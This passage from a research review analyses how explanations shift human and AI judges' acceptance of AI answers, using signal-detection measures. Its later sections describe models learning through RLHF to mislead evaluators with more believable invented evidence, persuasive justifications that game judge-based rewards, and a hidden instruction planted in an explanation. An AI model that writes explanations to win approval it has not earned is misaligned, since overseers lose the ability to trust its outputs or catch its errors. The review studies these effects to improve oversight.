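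The researchers infer that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to evidence. The difference in F between the first two rows is not significant, but its interval extends to a rise of about 12 points. Everyone had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Testing that would require a second set of groups with the same explanations but no documents. The d′ of about 1 is much higher than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but that experiment used questions chosen to mislead, and people in this one also saw the AI's certainty.

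### No gain on visual puzzles, a large gain on law questions

Cohen and colleagues also separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer by revealing them one at a time. They had 27 students try to solve visual puzzles by choosing which of eight shapes completed a pattern. The students first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

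| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding the explanation only made them more confident. In the 206 cases where a student had at first disagreed with the AI, the explanation didn't increase acceptance of right answers. When the AI was right, students gave its answer in 70 of 108 cases before the explanation and 67 after. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer in 33 of 98 cases both before and after. In these cases, the explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy or make students more likely to accept whatever the AI said. However, students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The effect might be larger if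 the explanation arrived with the answer.

The law school questions gave a very different result. Four groups of 20 students each answered ten questions, with ChatGPT-5 right on six. Cohen and colleagues report agreement with right AI answers, which is H, and "recovery", the share of wrong AI answers for which the student picked the correct option instead:

| Shown with the AI's answer | H | Recovery | Accuracy |
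| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

We can't calculate d′ because a student can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so recovery is not the same as 1 − F. But blanket acceptance can't explain the last row, since accepting more of the AI's wrong answers would have lowered recovery, which instead rose by 20 points. With the model's explanations, students did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

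This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that an ordinary one-sided explanation can help people catch errors, but it comes from only four wrong answers, with 80 verdicts on them per group. The difference in recovery is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the verdicts as independent, and one or two explanations with obvious flaws could account for much of it. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. A replication with 40 wrong answers would be well worth running.

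### Checkability and the cost of checking

There are two main accounts of why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. It can take a very long time to work out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

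They support this with a table of 29 tests from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation made the answer checkable in five tests, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 tests where they judge that it didn't, the pair did better than either alone in only three, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

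The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, in studies whose results had already appeared, so the results may have influenced the classification. Their outcome measure also compares the partners' combined accuracy with each partner's own, which depends on how skilled the two are as well as on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the work of checking the AI's answer against the work of solving the problem themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation reduces false acceptance when it makes checking much less work than solving the problem. If the problem is easy, people don't need the explanation, and if checking the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, they may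 not bother.

The researchers tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. On the small and medium mazes, people with the highlighted path accepted wrong answers about as often as people without it. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, they accepted clearly fewer. The researchers had predicted a reduction on the medium mazes too, so the results support the general idea but not their estimate of how large a maze must be before explanations help.

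The second study gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). People could still check it in principle, but they had to trace each step. They accepted wrong answers more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. This result is the best reason to add the effort of checking to Fok and Weld's account. They write of explanations that "efficiently verify" an answer, but they classify studies only by whether checking is possible. In a third study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

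Lower false acceptance could also come from general scepticism, which would make people reject more right answers. However, accuracy on the largest mazes rose when people saw the highlighted path. General scepticism would have lowered it, because four fifths of the AI's answers were right. Discrimination therefore probably improved, but the researchers had designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible flaw, and a language model's defence of a wrong answer may not contain one.

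In the fourth study, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct solution earned 50 cents rather than one cent. The higher rate made checking more worthwhile. As a rough estimate, if the AI is wrong on a quarter of the mazes, a flawless check adds an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. By the same reasoning, checking becomes less worthwhile as an AI improves. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, a flawless check would add only half a cent per maze on average, even at the higher rate.

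People do seem to save effort in this way. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, and researchers hid an instruction to choose a particular answer inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. But the hidden instruction appeared on the easiest case, where the AI always agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was little reason to read the explanation. Participants made their final decision in about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them than when it didn't. An explanation is therefore least likely to expose an error that the person and the AI share.

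The two accounts fit many of the other results. Explanations did not improve accuracy when people judged predictions about whether a student had passed, which a few facts about the student's home life and study habits cannot confirm. Sources did improve discrimination on factual questions, which a link to a reliable page can settle. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because people have to translate the words back into shapes, whereas they can compare an argument about a law question directly with the text.

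The law questions also expose a weakness in the accounts. Fok and Weld classify the expert-written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they brought no gain, as uncheckable. Cohen and colleagues reused these arguments and found that they helped much less than the model's own explanations on the same ten questions. Both were written arguments for an answer, so the type of task and the type of explanation are not enough to predict which explanations people can check. The theory can't be tested if researchers decide that an explanation was checkable only after seeing that it helped.

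A fair test would measure separately how easily people can check each explanation. One group could judge whether each explanation holds up while researchers time them. A second group would then decide whether to accept the answers, with and without the explanations. If the accounts are right, d′ should rise most for explanations whose flaws the first group found quickly, and acceptance of wrong answers should rise most for explanations whose flaws the first group missed.

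## AI judges, and approval used as a training signal

Plausible explanations can make AI judges more likely to accept an answer, just as they do with people. When developers use the judges' verdicts as training rewards, this tendency also affects what other models learn to write.

### Fourteen judges and a fixed set of answers

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE ("judge under plausible explanation") from questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tempt models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of these questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI models then judged each answer against the image, without seeing the correct answer.

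Each answer appeared alone and with several kinds of text: the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written with the answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats. There were also two controls, generic filler and reasoning borrowed from another question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges:

| Shown with the answer | H | F | Change in c | Change in d′ |
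| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When answers came with a plausible explanation, the judges' rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by 10.7 to 11.6 points for right ones. The 95% intervals for the change in c lie well below zero. Those for the change in d′ run from about −0.2 to +0.3, so a modest change in discrimination is still possible. Its direction is unclear, because H − F fell by about 2 points while the log-odds difference rose by about 0.2.

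Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. If 90% of the answers had been right, accuracy with the plain justification would have risen from about 73% to 82% at the same H and F.

The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for the filler. Arguments based on threats reduced rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and arguments packed with information reduced it by 14.4. Across the 41 techniques, there was no correlation between how rhetorical the text was and how well it worked, so a filter for manipulative language would miss most of the problem.

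The filler made judges only slightly stricter, so extra text alone doesn't explain the shift. Reasoning about another question made all 14 judges much stricter, so the content clearly affected their verdicts. But this irrelevant text made them more likely to reject an answer whether it was right or wrong, and rejection of right answers rose by 30.7 points.

Two judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best discrimination without explanations. Its criterion rose by about 0.12 with every plausible explanation and by 0.11 with the filler, so the supporting content made almost no difference to its criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna kept roughly the same criterion. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain justifications but also by 0.29 with the filler, so the content of the justifications may explain only part of the gain. With fewer than 100 answers of each kind, a gain of 0.50 is only about 1.7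 standard errors if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent.

Even on 70 easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The judges were shown only wrong answers in this set, so the result can't show whether their discrimination or their criterion changed.

Another test used 120 questions about objects in photographs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Plain justifications raised F from 27.0% to 42.5%. Cai and colleagues then drew a red box around the object that the answer named, which should have made the answer easier to check. F rose further, to 49.7%, while H barely moved from 96.0%. Even when the answer was wrong, the box drew attention to an object that was in the picture.

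### Telling the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges. The two most effective told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, or to work out its own answer first. The last two columns come from the average rates:

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 77.5% | 59.8% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive argument | 88.7% | 75.6% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
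| Persuasive argument, "be conservative" | 85.7% | 69.6% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Persuasive argument, "solve it first" | 86.7% | 72.5% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

Telling judges to be conservative undid about a third of the shift in the criterion, and telling them to solve the question first undid about a fifth. Neither instruction clearly improved discrimination. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive changed F by less than a point.

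Two small Gemma models account for nearly three quarters of the average benefit from the conservative instruction. With the instruction, one of them, Gemma 3-12B, rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. Its d′ stayed at 0.64. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly more likely to accept wrong answers.

The test of solving first was weak because judges had little room to work out an answer. The prompt allowed them to output only a single letter, and the researchers had set the commercial models' hidden reasoning to its lowest level. In a separate test, six open models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 without the reasoning step. Judges that reason at length might resist explanations better, but we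 can't tell from this experiment.

### Long reasoning chains

The explanations in JUPE were mostly 80 to 100 words long, much shorter than the text that reasoning models often generate before they answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had AI judges assess answers with and without this text. The judges said whether they were certain that an answer was correct, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection. The table covers 500 short factual questions, with H, F and d′ calculated from the published shares. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it:

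| Judge | Answers from | H | F | d′ | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 58% → 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.5 → 1.4 | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 76% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 2.5 → 0.7 | 88% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.6 → 0.4 | 90% → 56% |

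Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, citing DeepSeek's rise in accuracy in the second row. But DeepSeek's d′ didn't improve. Its accuracy rose because it became much stricter and only 23% of Qwen's answers were right. Claude's accuracy on the same answers also rose, although its d′ fell. If most of the answers had been right, both judges would have lost accuracy.

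In the last two rows, reading DeepSeek's reasoning led Claude to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones. This is worse than blanket acceptance, and a change in the criterion alone cannot produce it. The drop in Claude's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may be unusually large, though. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, caught about two thirds of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answer, compared with less than a quarter of Qwen's. DeepSeek's wrong answers may have had some feature that made them easier to spot until the reasoning hid it.

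Results on school mathematics were different. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of those problems correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 26 with it. Seeing the reasoning also made it almost stop rejecting right answers, so its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. Its d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.8, but the 1.8 depends on only 30 wrong answers and one rejected right answer.

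Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When the facts came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. About 45% of these answers were right, so DeepSeek must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones. As with the borrowed reasoning in JUPE, clumsy text counted against correct answers.

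### When acceptance is the reward

Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts and 0 for each answer the judge rejects. The average reward is then the acceptance rate, pH + (1 − p)F. The model can raise its reward by getting more answers right, which increases p. It can also learn to write explanations that lower the judge's criterion, which increases H and F and so raises the average reward for both right and wrong answers.

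At the average rates from JUPE, adding a plain justification to the same answers raises the reward from 66.5% to 78.3%. Without explanations, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds only H − F, or 0.19 points. A model that answered every question correctly but gave no explanations would get a reward of 76.7%, less than a model that is right 47% of the time and justifies every answer.

A model trained on acceptance would also learn to write the wrong kind of explanation. In the earlier example of the student with a d′ of 1, explanation A only lowered her criterion, while explanation B improved her discrimination. If the AI is right 80% of the time, A raises acceptance by about 16 points and B by about 5. If it is right half the time, A raises acceptance by 17 points and B doesn't raise it at all, because B makes her accept more right answers and reject just as many additional wrong ones.

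As this continues, the incentive to be right weakens. The extra reward for a right answer over a wrong one is H − F, which for the student fell from 38 points to 14 with the most persuasive explanation. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward for a question, but an answer still earns an above-average reward if its explanation is more persuasive than those in the model's other attempts.

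### When the judge compares two answers

Developers often ask the judge which of two answers is better. In the equal-width normal model, a judge who picks the answer with more evidence picks the right one with a probability equal to the area under the ROC curve:

Φ(d′/√2)

The criterion plays no part in this choice. If explanations make both answers more convincing by the same amount, the effect cancels out. If they add b_R to the evidence for the right answer and b_W to the evidence for the wrong one, the probability becomes

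Φ((d′ + b_R − b_W)/√2)

Without explanations, the JUPE judges had an average d′ of about 0.6, which corresponds to choosing the right answer over a wrong one 66% of the time. Suppose a persuasive explanation adds 0.4 to the evidence for an answer, close to the average shift in the judges' criterion. A judge would then choose correctly 56% of the time if only the wrong answer had an explanation, and 76% of the time if only the right answer had one.

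If persuasive explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, these two errors roughly balance, so the judge's overall accuracy barely changes. The model still learns to persuade, because when both answers are right or both are wrong, the one with the persuasive explanation wins 61% of the time, a preference unrelated to correctness. Such pairs are common. If a model is right 90% of the time and its two attempts at a question are independent, 82% of pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones.

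Comparisons could show why explanations make judges more lenient, which accept-or-reject verdicts cannot. An explanation that only lowers the judge's standard of proof should give an answer no advantage in a comparison, where no such standard applies, but one that makes the answer seem more convincing should make it win. Cai and colleagues asked only for verdicts on single answers, so their results do not show which effect is responsible.

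### Training on human approval

The best-known test of these incentives is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are small by today's standards. It compared people's judgments of a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually using a second model, the reward model, to predict that approval.

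In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward based on people's preferences between chatbots and the other with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests.

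| Task and reward | F before training | F after training | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

Wen and colleagues calculated F only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument differed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote.

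Because the models' correctness hardly changed, we can estimate the changes in right and wrong outputs accepted separately. Approval counts all outputs that people accept, while the error rate counts right outputs they reject and wrong ones they accept. If correctness was constant, subtracting the change in error rate from the change in approval and halving the result gives the change in right outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs. This is +1.0, −4.8 and about 0 points in the three rows. Adding the two changes and halving the result shows that wrong outputs accepted rose by 8.4, 10.8 and 14.4 points. Evaluators therefore became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which is more serious than a general rise in acceptance.

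Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage, and that the model in training was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. Without the passage, a reward model can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can reward little besides persuasive argument.

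Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, was absent even then. But if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the training is still rewarding something other than right answers.

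In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, the original team argues that many developers also shorten their training texts and that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source. The critics did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The evaluators in the original experiment had the passage, and the finding that they accepted more wrong answers still stands. The critique mainly weakens the claim that standard training will produce such a model when the reward is based on enough information to recognise a right answer. The critique is also weaker for the programming task, where only about a third of prompts exceeded the model's length limit.

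### Scoring the advantage of telling the truth

Researchers in scalable oversight, the field that designs ways to supervise very capable AI systems, usually measure the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows how this measure can fail. A judge who believes whatever an AI says will be 90% accurate if the AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time, even though the judge provides no oversight.

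Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one, an AI argues for the true answer, and p_true is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other, an AI argues for the false answer, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to that. The score is

ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in each case. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

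The logarithmic score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so like H/F it can rise when a judge becomes more cautious without discriminating any better. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a different version that simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), the counterpart of H − F for judges who report probabilities. H − F is the right quantity here, even though it is a flawed measure of discrimination, because it is the extra reward a model would earn by telling the truth.

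They tested 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the advocates:

| What the judge hears | Score (maximum 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| An argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| An argument for one answer, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between advocates for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The right answer had no more of an advantage when the judge heard a one-sided argument than when the judge decided alone. Letting the judge question the advocate removed most of that advantage, perhaps because the advocate could respond to each doubt, although the advocates' instructions also differed. In a debate, both the right and wrong answers have advocates, so their persuasive effects can cancel, as in a pairwise comparison. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small for an experiment with 100 questions and one judge.

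The researchers told the advocates to argue for false answers, and a model that had learned to mislead during training might be better at it. Lying may also succeed on a few questions without this showing in the average score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, since a single piece of malicious code that gets past the judge could do serious damage.
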